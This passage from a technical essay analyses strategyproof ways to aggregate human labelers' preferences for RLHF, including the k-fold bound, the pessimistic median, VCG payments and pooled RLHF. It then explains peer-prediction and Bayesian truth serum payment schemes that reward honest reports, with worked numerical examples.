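Suppose labeler 1 cares only about detail and labeler 2 only about warnings, each with a weight of 1. Option A is worth 1/2 to each labeler, for a total of 1, while option B is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2. With honest labels, Pessimistic Social Welfare picks A. But if labeler 1 chooses as if they disliked warnings as much as they like detail, A seems worthless to them, its apparent total drops to 1/2, and B wins with 3/4. Labeler 1 gains 1/4 and labeler 2 loses 1/2.

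Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the damage can be much worse, with a single strategic labeler destroying almost all the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare would otherwise achieve. In their proof, ten of eleven labelers value detail at 1 per unit, and response A offers almost one unit of it. The eleventh cares only about humour, and response B offers 0.01 units of that. B also contains almost one unit of bullet points, which nobody values. If the eleventh labeler pretends to value bullet points at 10 per unit, B can score slightly higher than A. Total welfare then falls from about 10 to 0.01.

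This lie works because the method accepts a weight of 10 even though nobody's true weight is above 1. A cap of 1 would have stopped it, but it would also limit the influence of people who sincerely care ten times as much as others.

### The k-fold bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method can produce a model with only 1/k of the welfare of the best model, however much data the method uses.

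The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a response, and each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship or have at most two possible winners. Suppose labeler 1 is the dictator, and all the others most prefer labeler 1's second choice and find labeler 1's favourite nearly worthless. Labeler 1's favourite then wins with a total value of about 1, when the others' favourite would have given almost k, where k is the number of labelers. If only two responses can win, every labeler may find both nearly worthless.

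Language models usually choose their responses partly at random, so the paper's appendix treats rules that use chance separately. It cites Gibbard for the claim that such a rule, if strategyproof, must be a lottery over dictatorships and duple rules. It then considers labelers who have different favourites but share a second choice, as in the earlier example where the compromise lost. Dictatorships never pick the compromise because the dictator's favourite always wins. Duple rules allow only two possible winners, which rarely include the compromise when there are many options.

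Gibbard's 1977 theorem is less restrictive than this, because it allows any unilateral rule, not only dictatorships. One unilateral rule lets labeler 1 choose only from the list of possible compromises. This rule is strategyproof, and in the cases used in the proof it would always select the shared second choice.

For rules that use only rankings, we can close this gap by moving the compromise further down each labeler's list, for example to hundredth place, behind 99 options that no other labeler likes. A strategyproof rule that treats options alike cannot make a labeler's hundredth choice more likely than any of the 99 above it, so a unilateral rule picks the compromise at most 1 per cent of the time. A rule that treats options unequally must do at least as badly for some assignment of options to places.

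Unlike rankings, comparison data also reveal how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has an explicit description of all the strategyproof lotteries that can use this information. The published proof therefore establishes the k-fold bound for methods that don't use chance, but not fully for methods that use both chance and strength of preference.

Random dictatorship reaches the bound. If every labeler values every response at zero or more, its expected welfare is always at least 1/k of the best possible, because each labeler gets their favourite response with probability 1/k.

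### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that training can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. They then propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that the data leave plausible.
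3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Choose the model that scores best under whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.

If features are independent, the best model maximizes every feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes the rest, so only the sign of the median matters. Labelers can't change that sign in their favour, for the same reason that exaggerated ratings don't move a median. The algorithm is therefore strategyproof when the reported weights are known exactly.

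The independence assumption matters a lot here. Labeler 1 gained from lying about warnings only because the model could not offer the maximum of both detail and warnings. Issue-by-issue medians likewise work for votes on principles only if the issues are not connected. Some features of real responses, such as brevity and completeness, do conflict.

With limited data, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i gains no more from false weights than

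constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, and κᵢ is larger when labeler i's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours less well. Labelers cannot influence κᵢ, because the developer chooses the pairs they compare. If coverage stays the same, quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the possible gain. Labelers may still overstate sincere preferences to protect them from estimation errors, but the paper shows that this does not worsen its welfare guarantee.

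That guarantee limits how far the chosen model falls short of the best one. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the limit is √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The second term grows with the number of labelers, so to keep it constant with ten times as many labelers, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons.

The first term shrinks as the group grows only if the median weight approaches the average weight. The paper's proof relies on this being true for a broad class of distributions, but the condition fails when opinions are lopsided. Suppose a third of labelers give a feature a weight of 3 and the rest give it −1. The average is 1/3, so more of the feature would raise welfare, but the median is −1, so the algorithm removes as much of the feature as it can, no matter how many labelers take part. The claim that the algorithm approaches the best model therefore holds only if opinions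 are roughly symmetric, or at least if the median and average have the same sign.

### Charging people for their influence

Payments are another way around the bound. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, each participant pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes the others. In the example with detail and warnings, labeler 2 alone would choose A. If labeler 1 reports honestly, the result is still A, so labeler 1 pays nothing and gets 1/2. If labeler 1 lies, the result is B, which is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 but 1/2 less than A to labeler 2. Labeler 1 must pay that 1/2, which leaves only 1/4.

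*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that trains a model for several clients with different preferences. It shows that if the company maximises total welfare without using payments, clients usually do better by misreporting their preferences. With VCG-style payments, honest reporting is a best choice for each client whatever the others report, and this remains approximately true when the reports contain errors.

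The scheme suits clients who already pay for a service. It suits labelers less well, since they expect to be paid for their work, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. VCG also requires people to value the model's behaviour in money. (Peer prediction, by contrast, pays people for honest comparisons.)

### Judging a model by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask how to combine people's reported preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They also assume that people value responses by a weighted sum of features, but they describe a model by what it delivers.

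Take a query z with two possible responses, and let α_z be the first response's features minus the second's. A model with weights θ picks the first response with probability σ(α_z·θ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The model's impact is

ψ(θ) = the average over queries of α_z × (σ(α_z·θ) − ½)

The impact ψ lists, for each feature, how much more of it the model delivers than it would by tossing a coin on every query. A person with weights θₙ gets welfare θₙ·ψ, the sum of each number in the list times their weight for that feature. If a model delivers 0.2 units more detail and 0.1 units fewer warnings than coin tosses would, someone who values detail at 1 and warnings at 3 gets 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so coin tosses would have served them better.

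Models with the same impact are equally good for everybody. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single model can achieve any weighted average of several models' impacts, or come as close to it as one likes.

People can therefore vote on each query separately. Each person's reported weights show which response they would pick for each query, and a voting rule turns these picks into a probability for each response. The rule can be a majority vote or give each response a probability equal to its share of the vote. As long as an extra vote never makes a response less likely, the method is strategyproof, because exaggeration has no effect and a false vote can only help the response the voter likes less. Gibbard's theorem doesn't exclude such methods, because it allows many rankings that weighted sums of features rule out.

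Under random dictatorship, the developer draws one participant at random and trains a model to suit them. The developer can instead train one model that gives each answer with a probability equal to its vote share, which gives everybody the same expected welfare. Suppose two-thirds of participants always want a cautious answer to questions about climbing, and the rest always want a frank one. The model would then answer cautiously two-thirds of the time and frankly the rest of the time.

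A model like this might warn one climber and not the next. Similarly, drawing a new participant for each proposition often produced contradictory lists of principles. The single model gives each person the same average benefit as the draw, but it does not follow any one person's coherent view.

### What the draw costs in welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare, using cases where a few people have a strong preference and most people slightly prefer the opposite. Suppose one person prefers response A to B by 10 units, and nine people prefer B to A by 1 unit each. Always answering A is best, by 10 units to 9. Random dictatorship answers B nine times out of ten. Compared with tossing a coin, always answering A gains 0.5 units in total, while random dictatorship loses 0.4.

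This is consistent with the guarantee that random dictatorship achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare, because the two results use different baselines for welfare. The guarantee's baseline is a level nobody can fall below, whereas the worst-case result's baseline is a coin toss, which can be better for some people than the model they get. If each person's less preferred response counts as zero, always answering A is worth 10 and random dictatorship is worth 9.1, or 91 per cent as much.

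Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss using four sets of real choices. In the table, the majority's lead is the average gap between the shares of people favouring each response. The best model improves on coin tosses, and the loss is the share of that improvement missing under random dictatorship.

| Choices | Majority's lead (percentage points) | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 | 15.7% |
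| Chatbot responses (Community Alignment) | 60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations (412 Food Rescue) | 52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 41 | 41.8% |

The draw led to larger losses where people were more divided. The losses are far from the worst case, but a quarter of the possible gain on chatbot responses is a lot to give up to remove incentives that labelers might not have acted on. The data cannot show whether they would have, since the study treats everybody's choices as honest.

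Among the 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment data, some fared worse under the draw than they would have under coin tosses. The same was true under standard RLHF and under the model that maximised total welfare. At high choice precision, meaning that people almost always pick the response they prefer, the draw produced the least variation in welfare between people in all four datasets. A developer can instead guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also test. But a guarantee that depends on the harm people report gives them a new reason to exaggerate.

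The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. In a test on 200 of its participants, the fitted weights predicted only 60 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, and the predicted probabilities were less accurate than a constant 50 per cent. The corresponding shares of choices predicted were 88 per cent for kidney allocation and 75 per cent for chatbot responses.

### Is ordinary RLHF strategyproof?

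Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule under certain conditions. Their result concerns a different method and a different kind of report from that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which seems to show the opposite.

The result of Wojtowicz and colleagues is about pooled RLHF, which fits one set of weights to everybody's labels without recording who gave them. Let μ_z be the share of labels that favour the first response to query z. At the best fit, the average of α_z × σ(α_z·θ) over the training queries equals the average of α_z × μ_z. Subtracting half the average of α_z from both sides gives

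ψ(θ) = the average over queries of α_z × (μ_z − ½)

Pooled RLHF has the same impact as answering each query by asking a randomly chosen labeler, so it is exactly as good for each person. If labelers always pick the response they prefer, μ_z is the first response's share of the vote. Pooled RLHF is then a form of query-by-query voting and is therefore strategyproof. If each labeler also supplies the same share of the labels on every query, it matches random dictatorship.

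When choices are noisy, labelers can manipulate pooled RLHF too. A labeler with a mild preference for A would honestly pick it 62 per cent of the time, but can raise A's share by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler always gains by exaggerating more, so no degree of exaggeration is optimal. But labelers have no reason to misreport which option they prefer. If they all exaggerated as much as possible, each would always pick their preferred option, and the result would again match the randomly chosen labeler. The developer would lose information about how strongly people feel, but no single labeler could control the model.

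Instead, the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined recover each labeler's weights, including their strength, and then choose the model that scores best overall. A false weight on bullet points can therefore change that choice. Under pooled RLHF without noise, labeler 1 in the example with detail and warnings would gain nothing by lying, because they honestly prefer B to A and would cast the same vote if they pretended to dislike warnings.

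| | Method | What a report reveals | Can labelers gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Separate rewards, then the best overall model | Direction and strength | Yes, even with unlimited data |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, noisy choices | One pooled reward | Direction and strength | Yes, by exaggerating |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, no noise | One pooled reward | Direction only | No |

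The reassuring result depends on conditions that real training often fails to meet. One is that training queries match the queries the model will face. Suppose a labeler dislikes jargon more than they like detail, and training only compares detailed answers full of jargon with short plain ones. An honest labeler picks the short answers, which teaches the model to avoid detail. If users never see jargon, the labeler does better by falsely picking the detailed answers.

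The result also assumes that the finished model picks responses with the fitted probabilities. Developers usually go further and train the model towards high-scoring responses, and Halpern and colleagues point out that strong training can turn small score differences into large differences in behaviour. The pooled scores also behave like Borda scores, which labelers can manipulate. In the colour example from the *Jackpot!* experiments, red led blue by seven points to six. If two of the three people who prefer blue falsely chose green over red, red would drop to five points and lose.

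People's choices are also noisy. In the kidney data, participants who saw the same pair again changed their answer about 7 per cent of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels often reflect no real preference. Strategyproofness cannot improve such labels, because the people who gave them had no sincere judgment to report.

### What depends on the features

Both papers assume that preferences are weighted sums of features the developer knows. The k-fold bound does not need this assumption, since its proof gives each response its own feature, and allowing more kinds of preference would only make strategyproofness harder to achieve. The examples of manipulation also hold without the assumption, for the same reason. Random dictatorship in its plain form, where the developer deploys one person's preferred model whole, is strategyproof without the assumption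 too.

The more hopeful results are less robust when the features leave out something people care about. The pessimistic median can then turn the wrong features up or down. The impact no longer captures everybody's welfare, so a single model with the same impact as the draw might suit some people worse than the draw would. The votes that the developer infers from fitted weights can also be wrong, and a labeler who notices this may gain by reporting false weights to correct the error.

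Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the assumption by adding squared features, which let the value of a feature such as waiting time rise faster or slower as the feature increases. The added features clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation. If the more flexible description was right, deploying a model built on the simpler one would have reduced welfare by at most 4 per cent in any of the four datasets.

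But the test covered only richer descriptions of single responses. A person may also care about how a model's answers relate to one another, for instance by wanting it to treat every climber alike, and no feature of a single response can capture that preference.

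## Peer prediction: paying reports for what they reveal about other reports

Another way to encourage honesty is to pay people for their reports, without changing the voting rule or training method. If the truth will come out later, as with a weather forecast, the organisers can wait and pay whoever was right. But nobody can check whether a person sincerely approves of a principle, so the organisers can only compare that person's report with other people's. Peer prediction pays each person according to how well their report helps predict another participant's report.

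The theory assumes that participants care about the payment and have no stake in what the group decides. It suits large votes, where people have little reason either to lie or to think about the question.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose the organisers ask whether people approve of a principle, and pay $1 to anyone whose answer matches a randomly chosen peer's. Everybody knows that the principle is equally likely to be a popular one, which 90 per cent of people sincerely approve of, or a contested one, which 60 per cent approve of. Before considering the principle, each person thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that a peer approves of it.

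A person's own reaction is evidence about which kind of principle it is. For someone who disapproves, the probability that it is popular falls from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

This person therefore expects a peer to approve with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. For someone who approves, the probability that the principle is popular rises to 0.6, so they expect a peer to approve with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78.

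If others are honest, people who approve do best by saying so. But people who disapprove expect 66 cents for a lie and only 34 cents for the truth. If they all lie to earn more, the organisers will record unanimous approval of a principle that as many as 40 per cent of people reject.

Disapproval still gives the organisers information, because it lowers the expected chance that a peer approves from 0.75 to 0.66. A payment based on that change can reward people for reporting disapproval even when most people approve.

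### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the forecast and what happens. The rule is proper if forecasters expect to earn at least as much by stating the probability they believe as by stating any other, and strictly proper if they expect to earn more.

Not every plausible rule is proper. Suppose the payment equals the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes that a peer will approve with probability 0.66 expects 0.66 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.55 for reporting that belief, but 0.66 for reporting that approval is certain.

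The logarithmic rule instead pays the natural logarithm of that probability. Someone who believes p and forecasts q expects

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

As q rises, the expected score changes at the rate p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). This rate is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is highest when q equals p.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, use scoring rules without asking anybody for a forecast:

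1. Each person reports only whether they approve.
2. The organisers work out what an honest person with that answer would expect of a peer. Here, approval becomes a forecast of 0.78 and disapproval a forecast of 0.66.
3. The organisers score this forecast against the peer's actual report.

With the logarithmic rule, the possible scores are:

| | Peer reports approval | Peer reports disapproval |
|---|---|---|
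| Person reports approval | ln 0.78 = −0.248 | ln 0.22 = −1.514 |
| Person reports disapproval | ln 0.66 = −0.416 | ln 0.34 = −1.079 |

If the peer is honest, someone who disapproves can expect:

- for the truth, 0.66 × ln 0.66 + 0.34 × ln 0.34 = −0.641
- for a lie, 0.66 × ln 0.78 + 0.34 × ln 0.22 = −0.679

Someone who approves expects a score of −0.527 for telling the truth and −0.561 for lying. The method therefore has a truthful equilibrium. People don't have to do the calculations themselves, but they must trust the organisers to do them correctly.

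The organisers can add a constant to the scores so that nobody loses money, and multiply them to strengthen the incentive. The differences here are small, so for a lie to cost a disapprover $1 on average, the highest payment has to be about $34 more than the lowest.

People who dislike risk may then misreport, because the payment for false disapproval is steadier than the payment for honest approval, though lower on average. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in tickets for a lottery with a single prize, so that a better score raises the chance of winning. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) develops a stricter standard, under which honesty must be at least as likely as lying to reach any given level of payment.

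### What the organisers have to know

The forecasts of 0.78 and 0.66 come from the 90 and 60 per cent figures, so the organisers must know the prior, which is what people believe before they consult their own reaction. The method also assumes a common prior, meaning that everybody starts from the same beliefs.

In the example, reporting approval and reporting disapproval have the same expected score when a person thinks a peer will approve with probability 0.723. Above that probability, reporting approval pays more. Suppose people actually think the principle has either 95 or 75 per cent support, and consider the two equally likely. Someone who disapproves then expects a peer to approve with probability 0.783, so the payments designed for 90 or 60 per cent support reward them for lying.

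People who know that their views are unusual have the same incentive to misreport. Members of a small religious community may regard their own disapproval as no evidence about anyone else, and still expect 75 per cent of people to approve. That is above 0.723, so they too would do better by reporting approval.

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, which might work for restaurants or films. They note that it is harder for new subjects, such as a research agency's first call for proposals on homeland security, and newly drafted AI principles are probably closer to that case. Where people's tastes differ in known ways, the organisers can calculate separate forecasts for each type of person. They can also ask people for their prior beliefs before showing them the question. (The Bayesian truth serum asks for a forecast of other people's answers instead.)

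### When everybody gives the same answer

Honesty is one of several equilibria. If everyone else reports approval regardless of what they think, a person gets −0.248 for doing the same and −0.416 for reporting disapproval, so nobody gains by departing from universal approval. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports don't depend on what people think. It also pays better than honesty, which earns −0.555 on average. Universal disapproval is also an equilibrium, but it pays only −1.079.

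*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that the original method has between seven and nine equilibria for yes-or-no questions. In one example, a restaurant satisfies between 40 and 80 per cent of its customers. Honest reviewers earn about 0.52 on average under a quadratic scoring rule, while reviewers who always report satisfaction earn 0.715. People in laboratory experiments have not always told the truth under such payments.

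To repair this, they first choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which answers depend on what people think. They then fine each person if all the others give the same answer. Nobody can affect their own fine, so the incentives stay the same, but universal approval becomes expensive. The group must be large enough that honest people are unlikely to be unanimous by chance. If a principle's support could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, 30 people are enough. The organisers still need to know the prior.

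As another defence against collusion, Miller and colleagues propose funding each person's payment from another participant's. The payments then add up to zero, so no agreement can benefit everybody. But honest people also only break even on average, so the organisers need another way to persuade them to take part. To deter smaller groups from colluding, the organisers can choose each person's peer at random after all the reports are in.

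Random matching helps less against a large bloc, because the bloc changes what honest outsiders should expect. Suppose a share b of participants always report approval. A disapprover outside the bloc then expects a peer to report approval with probability b + (1 − b) × 0.66. Once b is above about 18 per cent, this probability exceeds 0.723 and the disapprover also does better by reporting approval.

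### Asking several questions

With one question, the organisers can't tell whether two people agree because they both thought about it or because they both approve of everything. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, separate the two cases by asking several questions. In the simplest version, a person and a peer answer one question in common and one different question each. The person gets 1 if their answers to the shared question match, and loses 1 if their answers to the two different questions match. Nobody knows in advance which questions will be scored which way.

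If everybody always approves, each person gains 1 and loses 1, and so earns zero. Suppose instead that people are honest, and that each principle is independently either popular or contested, as before. Two people agree on the same principle with probability 0.67, because both approve with probability 0.585 and both disapprove with probability 0.085. Their answers on two different principles match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. An honest person therefore earns 0.67 − 0.625 = 0.045 on average.

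If each answer counts once towards a bonus and once towards a penalty, a person who disapproves also does better on average by answering honestly. An honest answer matches a peer's answer to the same question with probability 0.34 and to a different question with probability 0.25, for an average gain of 0.09. For a lie, these probabilities are 0.66 and 0.75, for an average loss of 0.09. The organisers don't need the prior to calculate the payments.

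The penalty also protects against the bloc, because the disapprover still gains (1 − b) × 0.09 from honesty when a share b of participants approve of everything.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. They assume that every question has a hidden right answer and that people who make an effort are right at least half the time. These assumptions suit factual claims about safety better than claims about values. But Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) show in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that yes-or-no questions don't need a right answer, as long as either answer from one person makes the same answer from another more likely.

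The questions must also look alike in advance, and the answer to one must reveal nothing about the answer to another. The three propositions about climbing would fail the second condition because anyone who accepts (a) and (b) must accept (c).

The incentive is weak when nearly all the questions have the same answer. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, if people are right with probability p and a share h of the questions have the answer yes, they earn 2(2p − 1)² × h × (1 − h) per question by answering honestly. (The published formula omits the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the paper's conclusions.) If p is 0.8, they earn 0.18 per question when half the answers are yes, but only 0.03 when 95 per cent are.

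### More than two possible answers

Rating scales cause a further problem. Suppose people grade essays from one to five, and when one person gives a one, a peer is more likely to give a one or a two. Two graders can increase their payments by arranging to report a one whenever they think the grade is one or two. This raises how often their reports match on the same essay by more than it raises the penalty.

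Shnayder and colleagues prove that simple agreement payments avoid this problem only if each answer makes every other answer less likely from a peer. They checked this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would probably fail it too.

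Their alternative, correlated agreement, counts two answers as matching if one makes the other more likely. In the grading example, a one and a two then match, so merging them gains nothing. Under this rule, no strategy pays more than honesty, and answers unrelated to the question pay strictly less. Other strategies may pay the same as honesty, for instance if two answers match the same set of answers. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that if no two answers have the same set of matches, honesty is strictly best when others are honest.

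The organisers have to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated, though not how strongly. If there are many questions, they can estimate this from the reports, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

### Payments as shared information

These payments all measure how much one person's answers reveal about another's. The standard measure is mutual information. If P(x, y) is the probability that one person answers x and the other y, it equals

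the sum over all x and y of P(x, y) × ln[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Mutual information is zero if the answers are unrelated. In the 90/60 example it is 0.0069, which is also how much honest reports improve the average logarithmic score, from −0.5623 for a forecast of 0.75 that ignores the person's report to −0.5554 for forecasts based on honest reports. The bonus and penalty measure the same dependence by adding up the absolute gaps between P(x, y) and P(x) × P(y) and halving the total, which gives 0.045.

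*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) compares equilibria using a general property of measures of mutual information. If people change their answers without drawing on another shared source, for example by merging, randomising or ignoring their true answers, they cannot increase the mutual information between their reports. A payment equal to the mutual information therefore never makes such strategies more profitable than honesty.

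If everyone swaps yes and no in all their reports, the mutual information between the reports stays the same. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, if the organisers don't know the prior, no mechanism can always pay more for honest reports than for reports that everyone has agreed to relabel in this way. This seems a minor worry, since everyone would have to coordinate for no extra money.

In a separate framework, Kong and Schoenebeck pay people according to the mutual information between their reports and other people's. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that this handles any finite set of answers, however they depend on one another. But the organisers must estimate the probabilities from the reports, and Shnayder and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only as the number of questions grows very large.

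Kong removed that requirement in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2020). For yes-or-no questions, four are enough. Two people answer all four, and the organisers divide the questions into two pairs. A pair scores:

- 1 if both people say yes to one question and both say no to the other.
- −1 if they disagree on both questions, and each says yes once and no once.
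- 0 otherwise.

The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores. Honest people in the 90/60 example average 0.045 on each pair, so the expected payment is 0.045², or about 0.002.

Suppose a person reports approval with probability x when they approve and with probability y when they disapprove. This multiplies the average score of each pair by x − y, and therefore the payment by (x − y)². The payment multiplier is 1 if the person always reports honestly or always reports the opposite, and smaller otherwise, whatever strategy the peer uses. The mechanism is therefore closer to strategyproof than the others, as long as people treat every question in the same way and independently of the rest. With C possible answers, it needs 2C questions.

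The drawback is that the payment in this example is zero about 98 per cent of the time. For honesty to be worth $1 on average, each nonzero payment would have to be about $500, unless people answered more questions.

None of these methods stops people from coordinating on an irrelevant feature they can all see. Suppose everybody approves of the principles with an even number of words, and half the principles qualify. People's answers then always match on the same principle and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5 instead of the 0.045 they would earn by answering honestly. People would be more likely to coordinate on whether a well-known campaign supports the principle. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposal to check some answers against known correct ones, but organisers cannot do that with questions of value.

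### Paying for comparisons between AI responses

These methods don't fit the comparisons that labelers make for RLHF, because the answers to different comparisons depend on one another. Someone who prefers response A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this dependence to design payments for people who each make only one comparison.

Their bonus-penalty payment uses three labelers and three responses. Labeler 1 compares A with B, labeler 2 compares C with B, and labeler 3 compares C with A. Write s = 1 if a labeler prefers the first response and s = −1 if they prefer the second. Labeler 1 then receives

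s₁ × s₂ − s₁ × s₃

Labeler 1 gains by agreeing with labeler 2 and loses by agreeing with labeler 3. If labeler 1 prefers A to B, that suggests that A is good and B is poor, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Labeler 2 is therefore more likely than labeler 3 to prefer the first response, as labeler 1 did.

The payment can also be read as a test of consistency. If labeler 1 reports preferring A to B, the payment is 2 when the other reports complete the order A, C, B. It is −2 when they complete a cycle, with B preferred to C and C to A, and zero otherwise.

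The method relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people usually prefer A to B and usually prefer B to C, they prefer A to C more often than they prefer A to B or B to C. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. Suppose all six quality orders of three responses are equally likely, and labelers pick the better response 80 per cent of the time when the two are neighbours in quality and 90 per cent of the time when they are the best and worst. An honest labeler then earns 0.4 on average, and one who reverses their answer loses 0.4.

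Ordinary transitivity does not ensure that honesty is a labeler's best strategy. In a counterexample from Chen and colleagues, people pick the better of two neighbouring responses 90 per cent of the time but the better of the top and bottom responses only 60 per cent of the time. An honest labeler then loses about 0.21 on average and would do better by reversing their answer.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the responses look equally good in advance and that all labelers judge by the same standard, apart from random variation. They prove that honesty is then a strict equilibrium, meaning anyone who departs from it alone earns less. Among equilibria in which everybody uses the same strategy, honesty pays the most, tied only with reversing every answer. Completing the triples may require additional comparisons, at most six times the original number.

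Chen and colleagues tested the payment on existing data, comparing honest answers with random ones. One of the datasets contains people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They first selected 249 people of similar background, to limit violations of transitivity, and calculated each person's average payment over 100 random triples. With the real rankings, 76 per cent of people had a positive average, compared with about half when everybody answered at random. Among all 5,000 people in the dataset, the figure was 79 per cent, although only 77 per cent of the sushi triples satisfied strong transitivity.

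The other dataset covers 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm and contains no comparisons. It is used to test a version of the payment for social networks, which rewards agreement with a friend and penalises agreement with a non-friend. When the question was whether a user listens to Lady Gaga, honest answers earned 0.37 on average and random answers earned almost nothing. For the Beatles, honest answers earned only 0.14.

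Nobody in either dataset was answering to earn these payments, so the tests show what honest answers would have earned, not how people would have responded to the payments. The tests also compare honest answers with random ones, which are easy to beat. Someone trying to earn more would look for a better lie. Reversing an answer always reverses the payment, so people whose tastes differ from their peers' could gain by reporting the opposite of what they think.

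Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a shared standard may fail when opinions are polarised, as they often are in politics. Suppose a third of labelers have the opposite preferences to everyone else, and know it. In the example where honest labelers earned 0.4, each member of this minority would now, on average, lose 0.13 by reporting honestly and gain 0.13 by reporting the majority's preferences.

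## The Bayesian truth serum

The payments designed by Miller and colleagues reward honesty only if the organisers know what participants believed beforehand. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), gets this information from the participants themselves. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Respondents earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and also if their own predictions are accurate. The method works with a single question, whereas the payments that combine bonuses and penalties need several.

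### The two scores

Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, set out the formulas. For a large group, write x̄ₖ for the share of respondents who give answer k and yₖ for the share that one respondent predicts. Write ȳₖ for the geometric mean of everybody's predictions, which is the number whose logarithm is the average of their logarithms. A respondent who gives answer k gets

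- an information score of ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)
- a prediction score equal to the sum, over all answers j, of x̄ⱼ × ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The information score is positive if the answer is more common than predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. It is a version of the logarithmic scoring rule, so respondents do best by stating the share of people they expect to give each answer.

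In the example of a principle with either 90 or 60 per cent approval, honest approvers predict 78 per cent approval and honest disapprovers 66. In a large population the results are:

| | If 60% approve | If 90% approve |
|---|---|---|
| Collective prediction for "approve" | 73% | 77% |
| Collective prediction for "disapprove" | 26% | 23% |
| Information score for "approve" | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| Information score for "disapprove" | +0.42 | −0.83 |

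(Geometric means need not add up to 100 per cent.)

Someone who disapproves thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that only 60 per cent approve. They therefore expect a score of about +0.17 for telling the truth and −0.12 for lying. Someone who approves puts that chance at 40 per cent, and expects +0.02 for telling the truth and −0.33 for lying.

These incentives are much stronger than those in Miller and colleagues' method. For a lie to cost a disapprover $1 on average, the information scores need to span only about $4, instead of $34. The truth serum uses everybody's answers rather than a single peer's, which is a noisy sign of what the population thinks.

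### Why the sincere answer looks surprisingly common

Disapprovers expect to gain by reporting their disapproval, even though they know they are probably in the minority, because the score compares disapproval with what people predicted, not with approval. A disapprover expects 34 per cent of people to disapprove. They also know that approvers, who they think underestimate disapproval, predict only 22 per cent, so they expect the collective prediction to be about a quarter.

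Approvers reason in the same way. They expect 78 per cent approval and 22 per cent disapproval, against collective predictions of about 75 and 24 per cent. Each side treats its own reaction as evidence the other side doesn't have, and so expects its own answer to be more common than predicted.

There is a more exact way to see this. Suppose someone combines a respondent's answer k with the answer of a randomly chosen peer, and uses both to judge whether the principle is popular or contested. When everybody else is honest, the information score for k equals the average, over all peers, of

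ln[P(true state, given k and the peer's answer) / P(true state, given the peer's answer alone)]

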